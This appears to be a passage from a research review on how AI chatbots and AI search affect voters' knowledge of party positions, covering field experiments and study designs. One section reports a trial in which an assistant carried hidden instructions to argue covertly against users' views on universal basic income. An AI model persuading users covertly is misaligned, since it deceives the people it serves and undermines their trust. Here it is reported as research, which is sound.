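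A general chatbot might also do better than these tools. BallotBot ran on a small model from 2024, and current models are much better at interpreting documents. A general chatbot that finds the right manifesto on the web does the same job as one built on official documents. The official guide was also a demanding comparison, since only 54% of the participants who reported having received it said they usually or always read it. For someone who would not open the guide, even a less accurate chatbot could be an improvement.

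The findings about learning should carry over better, since they concern how people use an answer rather than its source. Someone who asks ChatGPT about pensions will probably learn about pensions and little else, just as the VAA Bot's users mostly learned about the topics they asked about. Someone who copies an answer from Gemini has no more reason to remember it than someone who copies one from BallotBot. People may also forget wrong answers, so forgetting could limit the harm from errors as well as the benefit from correct answers.

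Curated chatbots have trouble reaching voters. Participants in these experiments used the chatbots because researchers asked or paid them to, and few returned to BallotBot when use was optional. General chatbots don't have this problem, because people already use them for other things.

Two projects should provide more direct evidence. Stanford Impact Labs reports that its team will test VoteMate, an assistant that draws on official ballot data, against the other tools voters use, and compare its accuracy and neutrality with those of leading general models. *CivicChats* describes an ongoing study that compares three kinds of civic chatbot with sources that aren't chatbots, and measures how well voters understand a ballot measure and its trade-offs.

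## Field experiments on everyday use

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers arranged for the conversations about politics to happen. BallotBot's users asked about rent control because a paid quiz covered it, and participants in the British trials researched topics the researchers picked at random. In a field experiment, researchers give a random group of people a tool, or change one they already use, and let them decide whether and when to use it and what to ask. Even if people learn a lot from a ten-minute session with a chatbot, the electorate as a whole will learn little if hardly anyone starts one.

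Who learns also depends on who chooses to ask. People who follow politics may ask often but have little left to learn, and the people who know least may never ask. But people who ask because they want the answer may pay more attention than people told to ask by a researcher.

Researchers have run at least three large field experiments on AI answers and chatbots. Their published results concern behaviour and attitudes, not what people knew. A trial in Benin includes a quiz on politics, but its results haven't been published yet.

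### AI answers in a newspaper's archive

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment that the Washington Post ran on its website from 1 October to 7 November 2024, covering the last five weeks of the presidential campaign. The newspaper randomly assigned readers to one of two groups when they first used the site's search box. One group of 26,639 readers saw the usual ranked list of articles. The other 10,922 saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five Post articles.

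Readers who got AI answers searched 29% more often, an average of 2.26 times compared with 1.75. They opened a cited article after 14% of searches. They were much less likely to open an ordinary result and more likely to search again without opening anything. They read about 18% fewer articles per search, but because they searched more, the number of articles per reader rose by 6%.

To see what information these readers had in common, the researchers used software to sort the Post's archive into 58 topics. They defined "shared information" as the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the group without AI answers. The group with AI answers consumed 69% more of this information. Each reader in that group also spread their attention over more topics, and the share going to the ten most popular topics fell from 40.7% to 36.7%.

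The increase in shared information shrank by about a third when the researchers removed eight political topics, including national politics, immigration and abortion. AI answers could therefore show more people the same campaign facts, but they could spread the same mistakes just as widely.

### Why "consumed" doesn't mean learned

Lee and colleagues counted an AI answer as consumed if the page displayed it, whether or not anyone read it. These answers account for 98% of the increase in shared information. If only opened articles count, shared information reached slightly fewer readers in the group with AI answers (35.1%) than in the group without them (36.9%).

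The researchers' main measure of total consumption rose by 82%, but it counts each answer shown on screen the same as an article the reader opened. If a reader searches for "Harris child care", ignores an answer based on five articles and clicks on a headline further down, the measure counts both the answer and the article. The answers were only about a tenth as long as the articles. Measured in words, the text that each reader opened or had on screen rose by 14%.

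Some people probably did read the answers. People who got AI answers spent about 74 seconds on search pages per search, compared with 60 seconds for the others. At four words per second, they could read about half of a typical answer in the extra 14 seconds. They may also have spent less time looking through the links and more time reading the answer.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't show how fully people read or understood what they saw. They also inferred each answer's topics mainly from the articles it cited, so their main measure can't detect whether an answer left out a condition or mixed up two candidates' plans. They didn't test readers' knowledge, so the study can't show whether readers learned more than the other group, the same amount, or something false.

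The groups differed slightly before the first search, but adjusting for this barely changed the results, so the comparison between them is reasonably sound. A bigger limitation is that every answer drew on one newspaper's archive rather than the open web.

### Hiding AI Overviews from Google users

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that, in browsing data from 2025, people clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. But Google tends to show overviews for particular kinds of question, and those questions might lead to fewer clicks anyway.

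Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, dealt with this problem by randomly choosing which participants would see overviews. They had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For some participants, the extension hid every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Most participants didn't work out what the researchers had changed.

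Google produced an overview for about 42% of the searches. For those searches, people who could see the overview clicked ordinary results 0.38 times per search, 38% less than the 0.61 times for people who couldn't. The top three results lost the most clicks. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the overviews received only about 8% of all clicks, so they did little to replace the lost visits.

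Party websites could lose some of those visits. Whether voters would then know less depends on what the overview tells them and what they would have learned from the party's page. Agarwal and Sen asked participants only how satisfied they were with their searches, and found no difference in satisfaction between those with and without overviews.

Unlike the Post's readers, Google users didn't search more when they had AI answers, possibly because people already turn to Google whenever they have a question, whereas AI answers gave the Post's readers a new reason to use its search box. The 29% increase may not apply to search engines in general.

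The extension took away a third group's choice by sending all their searches to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Many participants dropped out, and many others tried to bypass the change with other extensions. Those who stayed were probably fonder of AI than those who left, so the researchers treat this group's results as exploratory.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

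The longest of these experiments tested persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant with web search, voice input and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants could import their preferences from the AI they already used, and they spent four weeks getting used to the new assistant.

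On 4 August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, hidden instructions told the assistant to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally.
- Another 1,106 used the assistant without these instructions.
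- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The researchers estimate that the covert arguments would shift a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

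The covert arguments appeared in few conversations. After five weeks, a third of the group had seen the assistant mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention, but the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations.

Even though this effort was restrained, people who received covert arguments were slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably lose more users.

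### What the trial can reveal about knowledge

Velez and colleagues measured attitudes to basic income, trust in the assistant and opinions of AI, and asked whether people felt they had learned something. Their main results include no knowledge test. The closest thing to a knowledge item comes from a July pilot, during the settling-in period.

In that pilot, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with the assistant, which gave some of them only the case that social media is beneficial and gave the rest a balanced account. Hearing the one-sided case reduced agreement that "scientists agree that social media is harmful for mental health" by 0.19 standard deviations. The effect was still about 0.1 eight weeks later. By the final survey, it had shrunk further and could be due to chance.

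That question resembles a test of party positions because it asks what a group of other people believes. The result suggests that a slanted account can mislead people for some weeks about who holds which view. But scientists disagree about social media, so nobody can mark the answers simply right or wrong. The researchers didn't register the pilot's analysis in advance.

### How rarely people asked about the election

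Velez and colleagues searched the 202,521 conversations for words connected with the 2026 midterm elections, including the names of candidates and ballot measures in the three states. They found that 1,501 conversations, or 0.74%, contained such words. The average participant held 64 conversations over eight weeks, and fewer than 0.5 of them contained these words.

Real use looks similar. The researchers quote an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues more broadly made up 5.75%, so people talk about the issues far more often than the election itself.

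A tiny share of conversations can still involve many people. If everyone who raised the midterms did so three times, about 500 of the 3,160 participants, or 16%, would have raised them. The 0.74% figure is therefore compatible with Pew's finding that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for election information in October.

The small number of conversations limits both the benefit and the harm from chatbots. If each of the 1,501 conversations taught someone one candidate's position, and the assistant was right 85% of the time, the average person among all 3,160 would gain 0.40 correct beliefs and 0.07 wrong ones in eight weeks. With a perfect assistant, the average gain would be 0.47 correct beliefs. Accuracy matters a great deal to the person who asks, but at this level of use, greater accuracy would hardly change average knowledge.

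Several features of the trial could make 0.74% too low or too high:

- It ended on 28 September, five weeks before the vote, and people probably ask more as an election approaches.
- The search for keywords would miss a question such as "which party wants to cut Medicaid?", because it mentions neither the election nor a candidate.
- The researchers paid people $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, so some of the 202,521 may be chats that people started only to reach the quota.
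- The participants were keener on politics than most voters. According to state records, 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in those states.

The limit also applies only to chatbots, since an AI Overview can appear without anyone asking for it.

### From assigned to chosen conversations

Covert persuasion had a tenth of the effect of open persuasion, partly because many people never received the arguments. Among people the assistant argued with, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations. This is twice the average for the whole group, but still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

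The rest of the gap probably comes from how the arguments reached people. The assistant typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a conversation about another topic, while the open chatbot wrote 212 words in a conversation entirely about basic income. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

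The first part of the gap clearly applies to knowledge of party positions. If few people ask, a survey experiment in which everyone asks will overstate how much an electorate learns from AI. The second part may not apply, because a voter who asks what the Greens would do about pensions gets a full answer to her own question and isn't trying to resist it. She might learn as much as a participant in the VAA Bot experiments, or more, since she wanted to know. Or she might skim the answer because no quiz will follow.

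A chatbot's effect on knowledge also depends on who asks it about politics. Velez and colleagues expect these users to be the most politically engaged people, whose attitudes are hardest to change. If engaged users also know more about the parties, a mostly accurate chatbot could leave them worse informed on average, like the well-informed voters in the invented example of one hundred voters.

### The trial in Benin

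The field experiment closest to the question of what voters know took place around Benin's presidential election of 12 April 2026. Eke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, a public registration of the trial, describe a plan to recruit about 3,000 students at two public universities and divide them equally into three groups:

- one that receives nothing
- one that the researchers encourage to use a general chatbot through WhatsApp
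- one that they encourage to use the same chatbot and AskVera, a fact-checking chatbot.

The researchers pay for the chatbots, explain how to use them, and run quizzes with rewards to encourage students to try them. Students are otherwise free to use them as much or as little as they like. The main outcomes include scores on a current events quiz, beliefs about political issues, familiarity with the candidates, and voting. The researchers will also have logs of how often students used the chatbots and for which topics.

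Comparing the first two groups will show whether offering and promoting a chatbot changes what students know, and comparing the last two will show whether a fact-checker has any further effect. No group gets the fact-checker alone, so the trial can't show how well it works without the general chatbot.

A chatbot might also help more in Benin than in Germany or the United States. Only 32% of Benin's population has internet access, mobile data are expensive, and comparing several websites on a small phone is hard. Without a chatbot, many students may look up nothing. A positive result would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots help voters who would otherwise read a good newspaper or use a voting advice application.

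The study will probably give only a partial answer for other reasons too. The researchers planned to start on 2 April, ten days before the vote, and continue until 15 May. A final survey after that date would measure what students knew more than a month after the election. A current events quiz might not cover what the candidates proposed. If the quizzes with rewards resemble the final one, chatbot users could do better because they have practised.

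No results seem to be out yet. Eke and colleagues list the trial as running until 30 June 2027.

### Campaign trials that tested knowledge

Other researchers have tested what people knew or believed during a campaign, but they, rather than the participants, chose the conversation. Linegar and colleagues, who tested belief in rumours, surveyed 4,385 of their participants again the week after the 2024 election, which is a good way to test whether an effect lasts past election day. Ash and colleagues also ran their trial in the weeks around that election.

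| Trial | Who chose the questions | Main outcomes | Test of knowledge or beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Readers | Searches, articles opened, AI answers displayed | None |
| Agarwal and Sen | Google users | Clicks, searches, satisfaction | None reported |
| Velez and colleagues | Participants, with some suggested topics | Attitudes to basic income | None, apart from one item in the pilot |
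| Eke and colleagues | Students, with quizzes to encourage use | Knowledge, attitudes, voting | Current events and political issues, no results yet |
| Linegar and colleagues | Researchers | Belief in election rumours | Rumours, before and after the election |
| Ash and colleagues | Researchers, through a quiz | Knowledge of ballot measures | Ballot measures, with the source and a week later without it |

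The VoteMate test that Stanford Impact Labs is planning could add to this evidence if participants are free to choose their own questions.

A field experiment on social media shows that researchers can measure political learning in everyday life. In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks with notifications on. The group that followed news organisations ended up knowing more about current affairs than the group that followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art.

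Part of the reason may be that, once participants agreed to follow the accounts, they received news notifications whether or not they had a question in mind. A voter with a chatbot on her phone gets information about the parties from it only if she thinks to ask.

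## Study designs that could detect an effect on a whole electorate

To find out whether AI search leaves a country's voters better or worse informed, researchers have to measure a small change across millions of people. Most studies so far measure one part of this effect, such as the accuracy of the answers or what people learn after a researcher gives them a chatbot. A study of the whole electorate also has to account for what voters would have done without AI.

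### The parts of the net effect

Some voters use AI instead of another source, such as a search engine or a party's website. Others ask a chatbot but would otherwise have looked up nothing. Everyone else may still learn something, or lose something, because of what the first two groups do. The change in the electorate's average score on a test of party positions is therefore

$$\Delta = s_r\,(K_{AI} - K_{source}) + s_n\,(K_{AI} - K_{nothing}) + \text{spillovers}$$

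Here $s_r$ is the share of voters who replace another source with AI, and $s_n$ is the share who use AI but would otherwise not have looked anything up. Each $K$ is the average score that one of these groups would reach with AI, with its old source, or with no source.

In an invented case, 10% of voters replace web search with AI and score 2 points lower as a result, on a test marked out of 100. Another 3% would not have looked anything up, and they gain 15 points. The electorate's average changes by 0.10 × (−2) + 0.03 × 15 = −0.20 + 0.45, a gain of 0.25 points. A modest change in any one of these numbers can turn the gain into a loss:

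| Invented case | Replace search | Effect on them | Would not have looked | Effect on them | Whole electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | −2 | 3% | +15 | +0.25 |
| AI is worse than search by more | 10% | −5 | 3% | +15 | −0.05 |
| Fewer new seekers | 10% | −2 | 1% | +15 | −0.05 |
| New seekers learn less | 10% | −2 | 3% | +5 | −0.05 |

No survey has measured how AI users divide between the two groups, so nobody can yet fill in the formula for a real country.

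Spillovers can raise or lower other voters' knowledge. A voter who learns from ChatGPT that the Greens want rent control may tell her husband. But if AI answers take readers away from newspapers, and the newspapers stop comparing the manifestos, people who never used a chatbot will know less. In the starting case, a loss of 0.3 points for each of the remaining 87% of voters would cancel the gain.

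### How many people a trial needs

In the starting case, the 13% of voters who use AI gain about 1.9 points on average. If scores on the test have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is about 0.1 standard deviations. Averaged over the whole electorate, the gain is 0.013 standard deviations.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of finding a real effect and accept a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist. With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

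$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Turned round, the formula gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find.

If a researcher kept AI from a random group of voters and left another group alone, the groups would differ by 0.013 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 93,000 people in each. That calculation uses the British figure of 13%. With the 6% of Americans who had asked a chatbot where a candidate stood, it would take about 436,000 per group.

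Because *d* is squared, doubling the difference between the groups cuts the required sample to a quarter. Researchers can increase the difference by persuading more people to use AI, or by recruiting only people who already do. They can also quiz participants at the start and compare those who began at the same level. If the first quiz explains half the variation in final scores, the trial needs half as many people.

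| Trial, if AI users gain 0.1 standard deviations | Difference between groups | People per group | With a first quiz that explains half the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group has no AI, and 13% of the other use it | 0.013 | 93,000 | 46,000 |
| Encouragement raises use by 30 points | 0.03 | 17,400 | 8,700 |
| Encouragement raises use by 60 points | 0.06 | 4,400 | 2,200 |

The trial in Benin, *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, has 1,000 students in each group, and its public registration doesn't give a minimum detectable effect. Without adjustment for a first quiz, the formula gives about 0.125 standard deviations for a comparison of two groups. If the encouragement raises chatbot use by 50 percentage points, the students who use the chatbot because of it would have to gain 0.25, two and a half times the 0.1 assumed here. The researchers survey students at the start,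 which should help, but a finding of no effect on knowledge still wouldn't rule out a gain that matters.

### Encouraging people to use AI

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly nudge or pay some people to use a tool that everyone may use. They then test both the encouraged and unencouraged groups, including people who ignored the encouragement. The difference between the groups' average scores is the intention-to-treat effect. Dividing it by the difference in the share of people who used the tool gives the effect on people who used it because of the encouragement. If 50% of the encouraged group and 20% of the other group use AI, and the encouraged group scores 0.03 higher, the effect on those people is 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.1.

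The division works only if the encouragement affects knowledge solely through use of the tool. A message such as "Ask ChatGPT what the parties want" could also remind people that an election is coming and prompt them to read the newspaper. Researchers can address this by reminding the other group too, with a message inviting them to look up the parties wherever they like.

*Quality Not Quantity* (Frese, Hix and Lachat, 2025) reports the largest trial of this kind with a VAA. Before the 2024 European election, the researchers surveyed 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France and randomly invited half of them to use a tool called EuroMPmatch. According to the provider's records, about 40% of those invited used it. Several weeks later, the invited group did no better than the others in quizzes about the parties and EU policies, even though the tool contained all the answers.

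The researchers calculated that the trial had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, which they call very small. That effect is an average over everyone they invited, so with 40% uptake it corresponds to 0.25 among the people who used the tool. The trial would probably have missed a gain of 0.1 among users. The result rules out a large lasting gain, but not a small one.

*Do online voter guides empower citizens?* (2020) reports that, in an earlier German trial, a randomised invitation to complete a VAA during the 2017 campaign increased knowledge of the parties' positions but had no effect on turnout or vote choice. If the researchers split the sample of just over 1,000 people evenly, the trial would usually detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more, and a trial that small tends to overestimate any effect it does find.

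Encouraging a random group of people to use a tool works poorly as an experiment when the tool is already popular, because many people in the comparison group use it anyway. Germann and Gemenis argue in *Getting out the Vote with Voting Advice Applications* that surveys then support causal conclusions better than randomised experiments do. Frese and colleagues dealt with the problem by choosing a little-known voting advice application over the popular Wahl-O-Mat. Researchers studying ChatGPT can't do the same, because a little-known alternative would be a different product from the one voters use.

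A more important limit for the electorate is that the trial measures the effect on people who use AI because someone encouraged them to, and they may differ from people who already ask chatbots about politics. Those who needed encouragement may know less and gain more, or care less and skim the answer. Their results are therefore better evidence of what would happen if AI use spread than of the effect AI is having now.

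### Paying users to stop

To learn about existing users, a researcher can take the tool away from some of them. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) did this for social media in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. For the Facebook experiment, they recruited 19,857 people who used it for more than 15 minutes a day. They paid a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to do so for only the first of those weeks. They paid both groups so that the two would have similar experiences and similar dropout rates. The six-week offer cut the share using Facebook on a given day by about 83%.

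The researchers tested three kinds of knowledge: where the candidates stood on policy, which recent news events were real, and which circulating claims were true. The combined score fell by 0.033 standard deviations among people without Facebook, with an interval from −0.069 to 0.003. This near-zero average combines changes in opposite directions. People without Facebook became worse at recognising real news events (−0.098) but may have become slightly better at rejecting misinformation (+0.042, which did not pass the researchers' threshold for significance). For comparison, graduates scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on the news questions than people without a degree.

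Neither of those changes concerns candidates' positions, so the trial gives little evidence that Facebook taught people where candidates stood. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), also found that four weeks without Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections reduced factual knowledge of the news.

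A withdrawal trial, which pays people to stop using AI for politics, suits AI search because it needs only people who already use it this way, so non-users don't dilute the result. If payment cut their use by 60 percentage points, 2,200 people per group would be enough with a quiz before the trial, compared with 46,000 for a trial on the general public. To estimate the effect on the whole electorate, researchers would then multiply the result by the share of voters who use AI for politics.

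The second reason is that the trial shows what people do instead of using Facebook. They spent about a quarter of the time they saved on other apps the researchers could track, mostly social media. They also reported getting political information about 4% less often from all sources combined. A similar record for AI users would show how many turn to a search engine instead and how many look up nothing, which are the two shares used in the formula.

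Recruitment is the main weakness of experiments that pay people to stop using a service. For one such experiment, Meta showed invitations to 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 0.2% of them ended up in the main sample. Those who did were more liberal and more engaged with civic content than other users. Weighting can correct for these differences but not for unmeasured ones. People who depend on ChatGPT for work might refuse to give it up for any amount researchers could afford. A request to avoid it only for political questions would be easier to accept, but compliance would be much harder to check.

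A company could avoid both problems by switching a feature off for a random group of its users. Meta did this for *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, in which political ads were removed from the feeds of random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The removal had no detectable effect on political knowledge. Google could hide AI Overviews on election searches in the same way, and outside researchers could quiz both groups. This would cost Google little, but it would have to guarantee publication whatever the results, as Meta did for the academics in the 2020 study.

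### Randomising whole districts

If AI users pass on what they learn, or if local newspapers lose readers to AI, a trial that randomises individuals will miss the effect on people who don't use it. It will also understate the effect on users if they talk to people in the comparison group. Researchers can measure local spillovers by encouraging AI use in randomly chosen districts and testing a sample of all voters there, whether or not they received the encouragement.

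This costs precision, because people in the same district resemble one another. The required sample grows by the design effect

$$1 + (m - 1)\,\rho$$

where *m* is the number of people tested in each district and *ρ* is the share of the variation in knowledge that lies between districts. If *ρ* is 0.02 and researchers test 50 people per district, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. An encouragement trial that needed 17,400 people per group then needs about 34,500, or 690 districts in each group.

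Germany's 299 constituencies are too few. Testing more people in each would not change that, because as *m* grows the number of districts needed per group falls only towards 17,400 × 0.02, or about 350. There are far more municipalities, but people in small neighbouring towns share workplaces and newspapers, so the effect would spread across the boundaries.

Some spillovers reach every district at once, as would happen if a national newspaper cut its election coverage because it had lost readers to AI Overviews. Allcott and colleagues raise the same problem for their own trial on individuals, which can't show whether removing Facebook for everyone would change how people get information and what the media cover.

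### Staggered launches and the spread of television

When a new medium reaches some places years before others, researchers can compare how knowledge changes in the early and late places. Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used this approach to study the arrival of television in the United States. Commercial broadcasting began in 1941, but a wartime ban on building stations and a freeze on new licences from 1948 to 1952 meant that some cities got television more than a decade after others. The freeze was a response to interference between stations, so it had little to do with local politics. Once television arrived, ownership in many areas rose from zero to 70% in about five years.

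Using a national survey from the 1952 election, at the end of the freeze, Gentzkow found that voters were less informed in counties with television, contrary to what many people had expected. People in those counties were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. Before the election, they were 25 points less likely to be able to name a House candidate they planned to vote for, which only 26% of the whole sample could do. After the election, the gap was 34 points among people who had voted in the House race.

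National evening news programmes lasted only fifteen minutes at the time and gave little attention to local races, while households with a television watched for more than four hours a day. In the terms of the formula, television replaced better sources for most people, and its entertainment also drew them away from political information. Easier access to information therefore may not raise knowledge.

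The evidence on knowledge is weaker than the evidence on turnout, for which Gentzkow could follow the same counties over three decades. The 1952 survey was taken only once, so counties with television may have differed in ways the controls didn't capture. The House estimate before the election is based on 653 people and has a confidence interval of about 2 to 47 points. The survey also asked for candidates' names, not their policies.

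AI search offers a poorer version of this experiment because the main chatbots became available in most countries at about the same time. Google introduced AI Overviews country by country, but there are few countries to compare, and each has its own parties and elections. Suppose that average knowledge in a country drifts by 0.05 standard deviations from one election to the next for unrelated reasons. Detecting an effect of 0.013 standard deviations would then take about 230 countries in each group, which is more than exist. Unlike television's effect, AI's is probably too small to show up in a modest survey.

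Staggered launches remain useful for checking claims about users. In *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?*, Benesch, Heim and colleagues studied the Swiss VAA smartvote, which reached different cantons in different years between 2003 and 2018. Self-reported turnout was 16.9 percentage points higher among smartvote users than among other people, but turnout did not rise when a canton introduced the tool. Its users were people who were going to vote anyway. Comparing AI users with non-users could be misleading by a similar margin.

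### Bans and outages

When a news source is interrupted, researchers can study the effect of losing it without running a trial. Gentzkow cites a study by Mondak of an eight-month newspaper strike in Pittsburgh in 1992. Residents who had lost their local paper but still had television knew less about the candidates and issues in the House race than similar people in a nearby county, though they knew just as much about the presidential race, which television covered well.

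The strike was informative because it lasted months and affected a source that many people used. A chatbot outage usually lasts hours. If 1% of voters would have asked about the parties on the day of an outage, and each would have gained 0.1 standard deviations of knowledge, the outage would lower average knowledge by 0.001 standard deviations. Detecting that would take 15.7 million people in each group. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, but no national election was near and far fewer people used it then.

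A change in company policy, such as Google's switch in February 2026 from AI answers to lists of links for some election searches, may be more promising. If Google made such a change during a campaign, while a survey was already running, researchers could compare people interviewed before and after it. They would need to know when the change happened and which users it affected, and they would have to separate its effect from those of other campaign events that week.

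### Panels linked to usage records

A panel survey tests the same people several times, and usage records show what they did in between. The 2017 German trial of voter guides combined a panel with records of its members' online activity. Software can also record what people see. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* describes a study in which volunteers installed an application similar to an ad blocker before the 2016 American election. The application recorded each political ad they saw, and the researchers later linked the records to turnout.

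A version for AI search would collect each question a person asked about a party and the answer they received. Researchers could then check whether the answer was right, which they can't learn from a survey. They could also compare the same person's knowledge across topics. If she asked about pensions but not housing, and her knowledge of party positions then improved only on pensions, her general interest in politics couldn't explain the difference, though a sudden interest in pensions might.

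Few panel members would have anything relevant to record. If 6% of a 5,000-person panel asked where a party or candidate stands, that would be 300 people. Comparing them with the other 4,700 would usually detect only differences of about 0.17 standard deviations or more, or 0.12 if members also took a quiz at the start. Any single topic also comes up rarely. Velez and colleagues instructed an assistant to raise basic income, but 40% of the people assigned to it saw no mention of the subject in eight weeks. Many people also refuse to be tracked. Only 5,691 of the 19,857 Facebook users in the 2020 trial agreed to it, although they received extra money.

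A panel without randomisation can't rule out that people ask a chatbot because they have already started following the campaign. A panel works best inside a trial, where random assignment shows whether the chatbot changed people's knowledge and the panel's records help explain why.

### Audits joined to surveys

An audit shows what a chatbot tells people about a party, and a survey shows what people believe. Researchers can join the two by putting the same party and policy statements to the chatbot and to voters, with the statement as the unit of analysis. *Citizens, Knowledge, and the Information Environment* (2006) set a precedent with the news, finding that people knew more about topics that received more coverage. Educated people gained disproportionately from newspaper coverage, while television coverage helped the least educated almost as much as the most educated.

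For AI, the researcher would look for voters' errors that match the chatbot's. In this invented example, she sorts party positions by whether the chatbot states them correctly, and tests users and non-users before and after the campaign:

| Voters who give the wrong position | AI users, before | AI users, after | Non-users, before | Non-users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions the chatbot gets wrong | 20% | 30% | 20% | 22% |
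| Positions the chatbot gets right | 20% | 15% | 20% | 19% |

On the positions that the chatbot gets wrong, errors rise by 8 points more among users than among non-users. On the others, they fall by 4 points more. If AI users were just less attentive, their errors would rise on both sets of positions, so the pattern suggests that the chatbot's answers changed what users believed.

This audit design could still mislead if the chatbot and its users share another source. When a newspaper misreports a manifesto, the chatbot may repeat the error, and its users may have picked it up from the same article. The audit also has to test the products voters use, with questions in the voters' own words, throughout the campaign. This design is cheap compared with a large trial and could run alongside one.

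### What the quiz should record

Researchers should fix the list of parties and statements before the campaign starts. If they choose the questions later, they may pick positions they already know the chatbots get wrong, or ones where AI companies have since corrected the chatbots' answers. The correct answers must be official, but parties often publish their manifestos late. Matthieu and colleagues had the Belgian party leaders' answers in time to test people before two VAAs went public on 15 April 2024, because their university had helped develop the tools. Other researchers could make a similar arrangement with the organisation behind a national VAA.

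The choice of questions affects the result. The Belgian quiz took half its statements from each of the two VAAs. Right after using the VAA designed for young people, participants had 14% higher odds of getting a position right, which raised their chance of a correct answer by roughly 3 percentage points. The general VAA had no effect. A quiz made only of statements that a tool covers will favour that tool, so a trial on a whole electorate should choose issues by their importance to voters.

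A longer quiz also reduces the number of people a trial needs. In the Belgian data, differences between people accounted for about 21% of the variation in whether an answer was right, and differences among each person's own answers accounted for the rest. By the usual formula for test reliability, a quiz with six answers would separate better-informed people from others with a reliability of about 0.6, compared with about 0.9 for all 42 answers. A trial using the six-answer quiz would therefore need about 50% more people than one using all 42.

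Each question needs a "don't know" option and a confidence rating, and the results should list correct, wrong and missing answers separately. People should take the main test without help, days or weeks after they last used the tool, because the advantage that Ash and colleagues measured with BallotBot open had vanished a week later. A shorter test with the tool open could cover people who vote by post.

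The first quiz may prompt people to look up the answers they didn't know. Leaving it out for a random part of both groups would show how much this matters. Another option is to ask about different issues in the first and last quizzes.

Researchers should also report results by party size and by how much participants knew at the start. Chatbots are probably less accurate about small parties, so a gain in knowledge of the large parties could hide a loss on the small ones. Comparing large and small parties requires few extra participants because everyone answers questions about both. Comparing better- and less-informed voters requires a much larger sample, because detecting a difference of 0.1 between the effects in two halves of the sample takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of 0.1.

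In *News vs. Entertainment*, Prior asked why Americans' average political knowledge had hardly changed although cable television and the internet offered far more information. People who liked news used the extra choice to learn more, while people who preferred entertainment abandoned the news and learned less. AI search could widen or narrow such a gap without changing the average, so the two groups are still worth comparing.

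### Errors that many voters share

Average knowledge can also stay the same while many voters acquire the same false belief. Suppose a test covers ten party positions. The share of AI users who answer correctly rises by 5 points on nine positions and falls by 45 points on the tenth, because the chatbot misstates it. The average change is zero. But if AI users are 13% of the electorate, nearly 6% of all voters no longer answer correctly on the tenth position, and most of them now believe the same wrong answer.

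Scattered errors tend to cancel out, but a shared error pushes voters in the same direction. In an electorate of 10 million, a mistake about a party's position shared by 6% of voters would affect 600,000 people. If it led one in twenty of them to stop voting for that party, the party would lose 30,000 votes, even though the average score on the knowledge test had not changed.

Voters also share errors without AI. In the Belgian test, 64% of the young people who had not used a voting advice application gave the wrong answer about the socialist party Vooruit's position on EU migration. Search engines can also have the same slant for all users. Before the 2024 European election, the four that Damião and colleagues tested mentioned the radical right most often.

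To catch errors that many voters share, the quiz needs to cover many party positions, divided among the participants so that nobody has to answer them all. A trial with six statements has only six chances per party to catch such an error, even with 100,000 people. Researchers should then publish the change in knowledge for each position, along with the wrong answers people gave and what the chatbots were saying at the time.

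### A design for a national election

The design below combines a withdrawal trial with a survey and an audit. It would suit a country like Germany, which has about seven sizeable parties and a well-known VAA.

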